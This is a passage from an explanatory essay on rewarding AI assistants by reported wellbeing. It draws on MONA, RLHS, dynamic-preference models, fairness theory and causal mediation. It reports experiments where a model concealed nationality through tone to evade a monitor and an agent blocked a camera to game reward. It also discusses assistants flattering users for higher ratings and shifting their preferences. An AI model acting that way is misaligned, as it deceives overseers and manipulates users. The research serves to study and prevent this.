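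Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time.

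With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and then used that difference in tone to decide. The model trained with *MONA* received the same rewards for each step, but scored only about as well as is possible without knowing nationality. Changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

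Another version replaced the overseer's forecast with a test. A second, fixed model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the first model earned reward for the result. The first model again learned to use tone, this time to sway the second model. An assistant rewarded for how its user responds is in much the same position, since it can also earn reward by choosing words that sway a reader.

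In a simpler experiment, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and get rewarded for both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed from the original team's released data that the agent used this trick in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training, and never after *MONA* training with an ideal overseer. The best version with a learned overseer also avoided the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer. These were small pilot runs, so longer training might narrow the gap.

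For the landlord question, an overseer could read the reply before the user does and predict whether it will help get the deposit back. The user's mood and opinion of the assistant would then not affect the reward, but the user's report wouldn't affect it either. The overseer would also need some idea of how users understand and act on advice, so this design still relies on a model of the user, but one held in the overseer's judgement rather than in equations that others can inspect.

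The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer within a single step. A reply that sounds expert may win approval whether or not it is right. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the system explain its action first could make this worse. If the user is the overseer, this design does not make flattery any less effective.

How much the method protects people depends on how the overseer forecasts. The most cautious overseer approves only steps that they could use to finish the task themselves. A less cautious one also approves steps that look useful for the system to build on. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice that a loan summary hides the applicant's nationality, predict a high reward and bid up the approval without explaining why.

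This caution prevents the system from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They presented *MONA* as preparation for much more capable AI systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

### Ratings after the results are known

The opposite approach is to ask for the rating later. A user who has just read some advice has to guess whether it will work, and the assistant can influence that guess by promising too much. The user has less to guess once the landlord has paid or refused.

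In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on simulated versions of such ratings. A language model played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, chose a product, received a simulated outcome and then rated the service. The simulated outcomes did not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so a false claim could not improve them.

The team then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Each participant had to ask the chatbot which products met a given requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Buyers later learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the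 price paid.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely differ, although one chatbot served people much better. This is strong evidence that delaying ratings can stop a chatbot from raising them through false promises. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because the experimenters could tell buyers as a matter of fact whether a television had 8K resolution. Nobody can tell a user with the same certainty whether a month of conversations has improved their life.

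Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If the rater sees $N$ steps of consequences, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. To apply this to ratings, they assume that people have fixed preferences and choose between outcomes according to their total value, with some random error. That is a user model in which neither mood nor the user's opinion of the assistant has any effect on the report. The training method contains another one, the language model that plays the customer.

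Real delayed ratings would still depend on how users report their wellbeing. A user who has come to admire the assistant may credit it with a refund the landlord would have paid anyway. Someone asked a month later may remember the compliments better than the advice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the system may already have changed the person who gives a retrospective rating, so the rating can reward manipulation even with a one-step horizon.

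Delaying the rating could also change the assistant's incentive from raising the user's expectations to lowering them. An assistant rated immediately would gain by promising that the landlord will pay. If the rating came after the refund, Rutledge and colleagues' happiness equation implies that the assistant could gain by having lowered the user's hopes.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because, in the loan experiment, judging results let the model earn reward by swaying a later decision. The chatbot in *RLHS* can also do this, since the customer talks to it before choosing. Swaying the customer was mostly harmless there because the outcome measured what mattered, a suitable product at a good price, whereas the score in the loan experiment rewarded decisions that depended on nationality. The choice between early and late feedback therefore depends on whether forecasts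 or measured outcomes are easier to corrupt, and for wellbeing both look vulnerable.

### Fitting the person to the model

A designer could also keep a simple user model and change how people report until the model is right. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal. Participants learned the scoring rules and then chose between pairs of short paths. The researchers wanted their choices to follow one of two rules:

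- *Partial return* favours the path that collects more points along the way.
- *Regret* favours the path whose moves fall least short of the best available moves.

The two rules can favour different paths. A path that picks up a coin but leads away from the goal may have a higher partial return than another path, but also higher regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong preferences from the choice.

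The researchers tried to change people's choices by displaying each path's partial return or regret, by teaching people to calculate it, or by changing only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | Target rule | People with the change / without it | Did choices move towards the rule? |
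|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, $p < 0.01$ |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, $p < 0.01$ |
| Taught the rule | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, $p < 0.01$ |
| Taught the rule, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, $p < 0.01$ |
| Taught the rule, then switched games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, $p < 0.01$ |
| Taught the rule, then switched games | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
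| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly, $p < 0.05$ |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant |

Algorithms usually learned the scoring rules better from the altered choices, but teaching partial return within the same game made learning worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that teaching regret didn't carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people out, although the comparison group's choices were already fairly close to the regret rule.

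In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers reworded the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider both the points collected and the prospects at the end of the path. Choices did not move significantly towards that rule, but did move significantly towards regret. A designer who rewords a question still needs to find out how people understand it, because understanding the question is the first step in reporting.

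All these methods deliberately influence the report. They differ from flattery in that the designer applies the change in advance and to every option alike. In the causal graph, this changes the equation for $R$ without adding an arrow from the assistant's action. If the assistant could choose the wording of its own survey, the graph would need that arrow, and training would favour whichever wording got the most stars.

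Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods leave people's underlying values unchanged. Their experiments could barely test this, because participants were judging paths by a scoring system they had just learned, whereas people judge their wellbeing by their own values. Replacing "How satisfied were you?" with "Did the advice help you get your deposit back?" might reduce the influence of mood on the answer, but a user who valued the encouragement would have no way to report that it had helped them.

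## Fourth view: approving a route is a value judgement that no model settles

A user who valued an assistant's encouragement could reasonably complain about a reward that gave that encouragement no credit. On the fourth view, even a perfect user model couldn't settle the complaint, because the designer has to judge what is good for people.

### When the person who judges can change

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues give this view a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, meaning anything inside the person that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a$ can change this along with the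 external state $s$:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good under one function and bad under another. In the landlord example, the user's mood and their opinion of the assistant would both be part of $\theta$.

In the paper's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His values depend on which state he is in:

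| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step according to his state when it begins. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points and each later one earns 100, so the totals over $H$ steps are

$$\text{always show: } -100 + 100(H - 1)$$

$$\text{never show: } 10H$$

Converting Bob gives a total reward of 0 over two steps and 100 over three, while leaving him alone gives 20 and 30. The system therefore does best to leave him alone over two steps but to convert him over three.

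The original Bob would score those three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of nothing at 30, while the converted Bob would score them at 300 and −300. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. This example is ambiguous even though the designer knows exactly how Bob changes and what he wants in each state.

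The fact that 100 is more than 30 justifies converting Bob only if a point is worth the same to both Bobs. Deciding by the higher score also gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could block the conversion by scoring the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, the converted Bob could reply with a higher score, and the exchange would never end.

A second example has the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. After a nudge energises her, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences but Diana's changed ones. Any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will contradict one of these intuitions.

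One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the influence worked by misleading the person. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the two cases, but doubt that designers could record everything relevant in practice. Much of the fourth view also holds even if the reply is right. A model can record that Bob came to believe something false, but someone still has to decide that this counts against the influence.

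### Eight choices of judge

Once the designer has a rule for scoring a whole history of events, the problem turns back into an ordinary Markov decision process, as Carroll and colleagues prove. The difficulty is choosing the rule. They compare eight:

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Result for Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
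| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks people in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for helping people develop beyond that |
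| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out useful influence as well |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, one step at a time | Leaves him alone unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Needs the value judgement in advance |
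| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward by the standards of $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one for which any other passing policy that is better for one version is worse for another. Inaction is the only acceptable policy in both Bob's and Diana's examples, so this trainer would train neither of them.

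The fourth row matters most for path-specific objectives, because the paper lists Farquhar and colleagues' method there. Choosing a baseline for the delicate state therefore also means choosing whose values count. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never tries. If an AI motivates him to write, he becomes a poet and hates it, losing 10 points per step. A system that scores the outcome by the values Derek would have had without it will push him into poetry and keep him there. The system has no incentive to change his preferences, but becoming a poet changes them anyway.

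These examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the numbers. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. A designer working on one narrow product might find an objective that works well there. But a general-purpose assistant will meet users like Bob, Diana and Derek, and a single objective has to work for all of them.

### Whether belief is part of wellbeing

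The working example treated $E$, what the conversation did for the user, as the thing of value. Philosophers disagree about what the thing of value should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the standard division is between hedonist theories, desire theories and *objective list* theories, which hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people regardless of what those people think of them. Some philosophers add a life-satisfaction theory, which equates a person's wellbeing with their own judgement of how their life is going.

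To see how much depends on the choice, suppose the survey asks users how satisfied they are with their lives. Add a variable $L$ for the user's judgement of their life. Suppose help raises it by 1 and flattery raises it by 3, of which 2.5 comes from the user's false belief that they handled the landlord brilliantly. With the other numbers unchanged, the theories rank the two actions differently:

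| Theory | Wellbeing in the graph | Help | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | $M$ | 1 | 4.25 |
| Desire theory | $E$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Life-satisfaction theory | $L$ | 1 | 3 |
| Life satisfaction without false beliefs | The part of $L$ that doesn't rest on them | 1 | 0.5 |

For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The path $A \to M \to R$ then carries a real benefit to the user, and a designer who cut it would discard part of what the survey was meant to measure. The user's opinion of the assistant still counts as a reporting error, except where it makes them feel better. But a hedonist need not approve of the flatterer, because pleasure counts over a whole life. A pleasant evening followed by months of worry about the deposit could easily leave the user worse off.

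The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the *experience machine*, an imaginary device that would give someone pleasant experiences for the rest of their life, as a more serious objection to hedonism. People who would refuse to plug in think that something besides pleasant experience matters. They would have a similar reason not to reward an assistant for improving a user's mood through compliments alone.

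On a desire theory, the user is better off if they wanted the deposit back and got it, whatever they feel or believe about it. Mood and belief are then both sources of error, unless the user also wanted to be cheered up. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) discusses the problem of addiction, which lets a person fulfil many more desires without seeming to improve their life. An assistant could likewise gain credit under this theory by creating a craving for daily reassurance and then satisfying it. Desire theorists respond by limiting which desires count, for example to those the person would have if fully informed, or to desires about their life as a whole. Each limit would lead to a different set of approved routes.

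The life-satisfaction theory changes the graph most. If wellbeing consists in judging one's life to be good, an assistant improves wellbeing through that judgement, along the route $A \to L \to R$. Only the later step, from the judgement to the reported number, can go wrong, as it does in scale norming. A designer who held the judgement at its baseline would remove every improvement in wellbeing from the reward.

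*Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) argues that this theory is a desire theory that counts only desires about life as a whole. It also objects that the theory would let people make their lives go well or badly for any reason, at any time, simply by changing their verdict. Its second objection is that, on this theory, nothing could be good or bad for young children and some animals, because they can't judge their lives as a whole. Readers who find these objections convincing can go back to treating the judgement as evidence of wellbeing that an assistant might distort.

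The *authentic happiness* theory is a middle position. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* gives the example of a woman who is happy only because she falsely believes that her husband adores her. On this theory, she is happy but lacks wellbeing. A designer who accepts the theory would approve the route through $L$ when the user's beliefs are true. The designer would then have to separate accurate compliments from inaccurate ones, which requires facts about the user's life that the assistant may not have.

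The theories agree about some routes. If an assistant gets a higher rating by remarking that most people give five stars, the user has no more pleasure, has fulfilled no further desire and thinks no better of their life. Withholding credit for this is still a value judgement, but nobody is likely to dispute it. The hard cases are the routes through mood and the user's view of their own life, which also matter most for a reward based on reported wellbeing.

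### The precedent of algorithmic fairness

Researchers on fairness in machine learning have already had to label paths, because they wanted to stop characteristics such as sex or race from influencing a decision unfairly without forbidding every influence. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive characteristic been different along only the unfair paths. Path-specific objectives use the same calculation.

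Chiappa and Gillam's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because a larger share of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam treat the path from sex to rejection through choice of department as fair, and only the direct path as unfair.

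The mathematics doesn't supply these labels. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) takes a set of unfair paths as given. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) calls the choice "a domain specific issue", and *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) declines to defend any particular choice. *PC-Fairness* (2019) defers to the law, counting an indirect path as discriminatory if it runs through an attribute that a decision-maker could not legally justify using.

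Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the graph itself. Separating paths requires *modularity*, the assumption that one causal mechanism could change while the others stayed the same. They argue that this assumption fails when one variable is part of what makes up another. It makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without belief in the resurrection, because that belief helps make Catholicism the religion it is. Similarly, they think the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status. The path through choice of department, which Chiappa and Gillam call fair, therefore includes some of what makes sex discrimination wrong.

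A similar objection applies to parts of the wellbeing graph. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* describes satisfaction with life as both a judgement and a pleasant feeling, which in practice seem inseparable. If so, an arrow from mood to life satisfaction would partly connect a thing to itself, and a designer could not hold one fixed while changing the other. The objection is weaker for mood and the user's opinion of the assistant, since people can be cheerful and still distrust its advice.

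In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues reply that causal models can describe the same situation at two levels. If a bird pecks at anything red, one model can use the variable "red" and a more detailed one can use "crimson" and "scarlet". Changing the colour from red to blue also changes the shade, which is harmless as long as nobody treats the two as separate causes. Race can likewise be a high-level variable made up of many social facts. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) does without modularity in a different way, using counterfactuals that trace a difference back to earlier conditions instead of cutting an arrow in the causal graph.

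These replies may justify using the graph, but they don't settle which of its routes to approve. Mossé and colleagues state that their framework still needs normative judgements about which comparisons matter, and that its contribution is to make those judgements explicit. Fairness researchers could draw on a large body of discrimination law to make them, but a designer deciding how cheerful an assistant should be allowed to make its users has much less guidance.

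### Who may approve a route

By default the developer decides which routes to approve, since the developer writes the reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies' economic incentives will often conflict with their users' wellbeing. A company would find it convenient to classify loyalty as a fair reward for good service, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their simulated recommender, but users might see the same route as making them dependent.

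Users could decide for themselves by stating preferences about how a system may influence them. Diana might say, when rested, that she wants nudges even when she is too tired to welcome them. Carroll and colleagues' formalism captures such a wish only indirectly, through the scores she gives to actions, and they suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another. But the system can influence these preferences too. Once converted, Bob would approve of his own conversion. Asking him beforehand avoids this but gives his earlier self permanent authority. If someone tells an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that instruction, the assistant has to choose between two statements from the same person about how to treat them.

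Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how a system may change people. The system would try to improve the user's wellbeing, as best it could estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set the user's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another beyond a set limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the user should not look back on the outcome with much regret.
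- *Bounded influence*: the user's preferences should stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the factual beliefs behind the user's preferences should not become less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence, for example, limits both the total change and its speed:

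$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}$$

where $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the distance at time $t$ between the user's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline.

These constraints can separate Bob's case from Diana's. Both would endorse the outcome afterwards, so reflective endorsement alone would let the system convert Bob to conspiracy theories, for the same reason that the final-reward objective does. Epistemic integrity would prevent this because the theories make his beliefs less accurate. It would allow the nudge to exercise, which leaves Diana's beliefs unchanged. It would also rule out telling the tenant that they had negotiated brilliantly when they hadn't, but not a deserved compliment.

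The proposal succeeds here by building a value judgement into the constraints, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. They describe the five constraints as one possible set and leave open the limits $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$, the measures of distance and the baseline. For an educational assistant, they suggest that the right baseline might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They also warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. So far the proposal is a mathematical sketch, and no experiment shows how much useful help the constraints would block.

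The law could take some of these decisions away from both companies and users. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect alone can meet the first condition, a system trained with a path-specific objective could still meet it, since such objectives remove a system's incentive to influence people but not the influence itself.

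The ban would plausibly cover an assistant that deceived users into ruinous investments. It is unlikely to cover one that flattered users into giving it a higher rating, because a higher rating does them no significant harm. The Act therefore rules out some of the worst routes but leaves most decisions about which routes to approve to others.

People help one another without settling any of this. A friend can encourage someone to take up running, or talk them out of texting an ex, without a theory of which self has authority. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs, because people generally help one another in ways they find acceptable. They compare this to voting, where people still hold elections despite proofs that no method of combining preferences is perfect.

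The comparison with friends suggests that a list of clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable routes could be useful to a designer long before anyone agrees on a theory of wellbeing. But a friend who flatters too much usually has other reasons to stop, such as caring about the person or having to live with the results, whereas training on ratings searches through a great many ways of influencing people and strengthens whichever get the highest ratings. Training is therefore likely to find the cases where the list is vague.

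## Can the effect along one route be measured?

After someone has chosen the approved routes, the developer still has to find out how much of each rating came through them. More data will help only if the effect is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value. In the working example, the records of help and flattery did not identify the effect, because two models that gave opposite rewards both fitted every rating. Randomising the reply makes the total effect identifiable, but even unlimited experiments may not identify the effect along a single route.

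### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments fall short. They allowed for every possible experiment, including ones that set a person's mood or beliefs directly. The effect along the approved paths still isn't identifiable if the graph contains a variable $W$ that meets three conditions:

- An approved path leads from the action to $W$.
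- An approved path leads from $W$ to the report.
- An unapproved path also leads from $W$ to the report.

Computing the effect would require $W$ to take its value under the new action along one path and its value under the baseline action along the other. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. If the graph has no recanting witness, and no two of its variables share a hidden cause, experiments can identify the effect.

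Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. No experiment can answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

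Farquhar and colleagues cite the theorem but appear to reverse its condition, making an effect unidentifiable when there is *no* such variable. This is probably a slip, since they then give an example of a witness in their own graph. Their conclusion, that experiments alone can't recover their path-specific effects beyond a single time step, follows from the theorem's original wording. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) also describes the obstacle as a variable that has to behave as though both actions had happened.

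### Two choices of approved routes

Suppose the designer of the landlord assistant approves only the route $A \to E \to R$, in which experience affects the rating directly. Under this narrow choice, help earned 2.0 and flattery 0.5. Experience also affects the rating through mood, along $E \to M \to R$, so $E$ is a recanting witness.

A simpler case with thumbs-up buttons shows what goes wrong. Suppose that users are in a good mood exactly when a reply has helped them, and that they press thumbs-up if they have been helped or are in a good mood. A plain reply helps one third of users and a detailed reply helps two thirds. At least two populations fit these facts:

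| Share of users | Population X: which reply helps them | Population Y: which reply helps them |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Only the plain one | Both |
| One third | Only the detailed one | Only the detailed one |
| One third | Only the detailed one | Neither |

Under the narrow choice, the detailed reply gets credit for how users would respond if they got its help but were in the mood the plain reply would have put them in. In population X, everyone would press thumbs-up, because each user has either the help or the good mood. That is 67 percentage points more than the plain reply gets. In population Y, the last third have neither, so the gain is only 33 points. But every experiment gives the same results in both populations, because no experiment can show how a user would respond to both replies from the same starting point.

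Avin and colleagues note that this obstacle disappears if every equation in the model is linear. The calculation then needs only the average benefit of each reply, not which users benefit from which replies. That is why the working example could give definite answers for the narrow choice. Real star ratings are unlikely to be linear, if only because a user who has already decided on five stars can't give a higher rating because of a good mood.

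Now suppose the designer also approves $A \to E \to M \to R$, so that the assistant earns credit when real help cheers someone up. Only the assistant's direct work on mood and belief, $A \to M$ and $A \to B$, stays unapproved. Experience now takes the same value on every path, and there is no recanting witness. If there are no hidden common causes and the developer can measure $E$, $M$ and $B$, the average rating along the approved routes is

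$$\sum_{e,m,b} \mathbb{E}[R \mid e, m, b]\; P(e \mid a)\; P(m \mid a^*, e)\; P(b \mid a^*)$$

where $a$ is the new reply and $a^*$ the baseline. The benefit comes from users who received the new reply. The mood comes from users who benefited equally from the baseline reply, and the belief also comes from users who received the baseline. In the working example, this gives the rewards already calculated for a designer who keeps the arrow from experience to mood, 2.8 for help and 0.7 for flattery.

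The formula works only if some users benefit as much from the baseline reply as others do from the new one. A baseline of doing nothing doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody gets a benefit of 2 from it. A developer could instead use a plain reply as the baseline, or find another way to give people the same benefit without the assistant's manner. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that researchers have paid little attention to this kind of requirement when studying effects through intermediate variables.

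Which effects can be measured therefore depends on which routes the designer approves. It is coherent to judge that users' pleasure at being helped should earn no credit, but an experiment alone is not enough to apply that judgement without further assumptions about the equations.

Requiring a measurable effect also conflicts with the proof about incentives, which covers the narrow choice but not the broad one. Avin and colleagues showed that every path-specific effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one that cuts only arrows leaving the action. In the landlord graph, such a cut always leaves the arrow from experience to mood in place. So the designer can have both an identifiable effect and a guarantee against control incentives only if being helped doesn't change the user's mood.

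### What randomising the reply leaves open

Even the broad choice requires that no hidden factor affects both mood and ratings. A developer can randomise which reply a user gets, but the user's mood still depends on the rest of their day. A recent promotion, for example, may make someone cheerful and, separately, more generous with stars. Comparing cheerful users with gloomy ones would then exaggerate how much mood itself raises ratings.

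In ordinary feedback data, the replies usually aren't even randomised. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that people often write the prompts whose answers they rate. A doctor is more likely than other users to ask about a niche medical topic, to get an answer full of jargon, and to like it. A reward model trained on these ratings might score jargon higher for all users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying features of the replies during data collection.

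*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out conditions for measuring an effect like $A \to M \to R$, the rating points that compliments earn directly through mood. Those conditions allow a hidden cause of both experience and rating, such as being hard to please, but not a hidden cause of both mood and rating. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) allows for more general hidden causes if researchers have suitable *proxies*, which are measured variables that carry information about those causes. For example, a user's past ratings of other services might be a proxy for generosity with stars.

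The remaining assumption is *cross-world independence*. In its usual form, it states that the report a person would give after action $a$ with their mood set to $m$ is independent of the mood they would have had after a different action $a'$:

$$R(a, m) \perp M(a')$$

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains why researchers want to assume cross-world independence. One experiment can measure how users' moods vary after a plain reply, and another can measure how users rate a flattering reply when the experimenter controls their mood. The assumption lets researchers combine the two results as though they came from unrelated people. Randomising both the reply and the mood does not remove the need for the assumption, because users' moods then no longer show how the reply would have affected them.

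Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that nobody can verify this assumption, even in principle, without relying on others that are equally doubtful. A direct check would need a crossover trial with no carryover, in which each user reads the flattering reply, returns completely to their earlier state, and then reads the plain one. Users can't return to that state because they have already read the flattery.

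Cross-world independence can fail even when every ordinary check succeeds. Andrews and Didelez imagine a gene that slows older people's walking if they have not had a knee replaced and worsens their scarring if they have. Researchers could correctly estimate the effects of surgery on walking speed and on quality of life, and the effect of walking speed on quality of life. They could still be wrong about how much of the surgery's benefit comes through walking speed, because the gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life after it. Similarly, a craving for reassurance might lower users' mood only after a plain reply, and make them skim the advice only after a flattering one.

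### A range instead of a number

Without cross-world independence, the data may still rule out some values. Suppose a developer wants to know how much flattery raises the chance of a thumbs-up by routes *other* than mood. Half of users are in a good mood after a plain reply, and 60% press thumbs-up. After a flattering reply, 80% of users in a good mood press it, as do 60% of the rest. With cross-world independence, the calculation is

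$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.6 = 0.1$$

so flattery adds 10 percentage points by other routes.

If the developer drops the assumption, they no longer know how the two groups overlap. Let $p$ be the share of users who would have a certain mood after the plain reply, and let $r$ be the share who would press thumbs-up if flattered while in that mood. The share of users to whom both apply must lie between

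$$\max(0,\ p + r - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p, r)$$

The limits are 0.3 and 0.5 for a good mood, and 0.1 and 0.5 for any other mood. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives 0.4 and 1.0. Subtracting 0.6, the share of people who press thumbs-up after a plain reply, leaves a range from −0.2 to 0.4. Through the routes other than mood, flattery might therefore make people less likely to press thumbs-up, or it might increase the likelihood by even more than the single estimate.

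This range comes from Andrews and Didelez's formula, and it already assumes that mood and thumbs-up share no hidden cause after either reply. Data from more users would not narrow it. Real applications can be just as inconclusive. In a medical example, *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) found that, without cross-world assumptions, the bounds were wide and included zero. A developer could train on the lower bound as a precaution, but an assistant might then get no credit for much of the good it does.

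### Experiments that vary one ingredient

The most promising experiments would randomise parts of a reply instead of the whole. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea by splitting a treatment into components that each act along a different route. An assistant's reply might consist of advice, which affects mood and belief only by being useful, and compliments, which affect them directly. In the working example, a trial with four groups would produce these average ratings:

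| | Without compliments | With compliments |
|---|---|---|
| The advice from "flattery" | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| The advice from "help" | 2.8 | 8.0 |

The column without compliments gives the rewards for the broad choice. The developer can get them without measuring anyone's mood or beliefs or making a cross-world assumption. No trial of this kind can give the rewards for the narrow choice, because advice that helps the tenant will also cheer them up.

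The split has to be possible in practice. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) show in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that merely imagining separate components doesn't narrow the range of possible answers when hidden causes affect both the intermediate variable and the outcome. Someone has to run a trial that actually separates the components, which is difficult with language. For example, "You were right to withhold the rent" is both advice and a compliment, and removing the compliment changes the advice.

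In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came close to varying only one feature of an assistant's behaviour. They used a *steering vector*, an adjustment to a language model's internal activity, to make the assistant more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In a separate study with 297 people, the adjustment changed this behaviour in steady steps and barely affected the replies' coherence. The team then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths of the adjustment for four weeks of weekday conversations.

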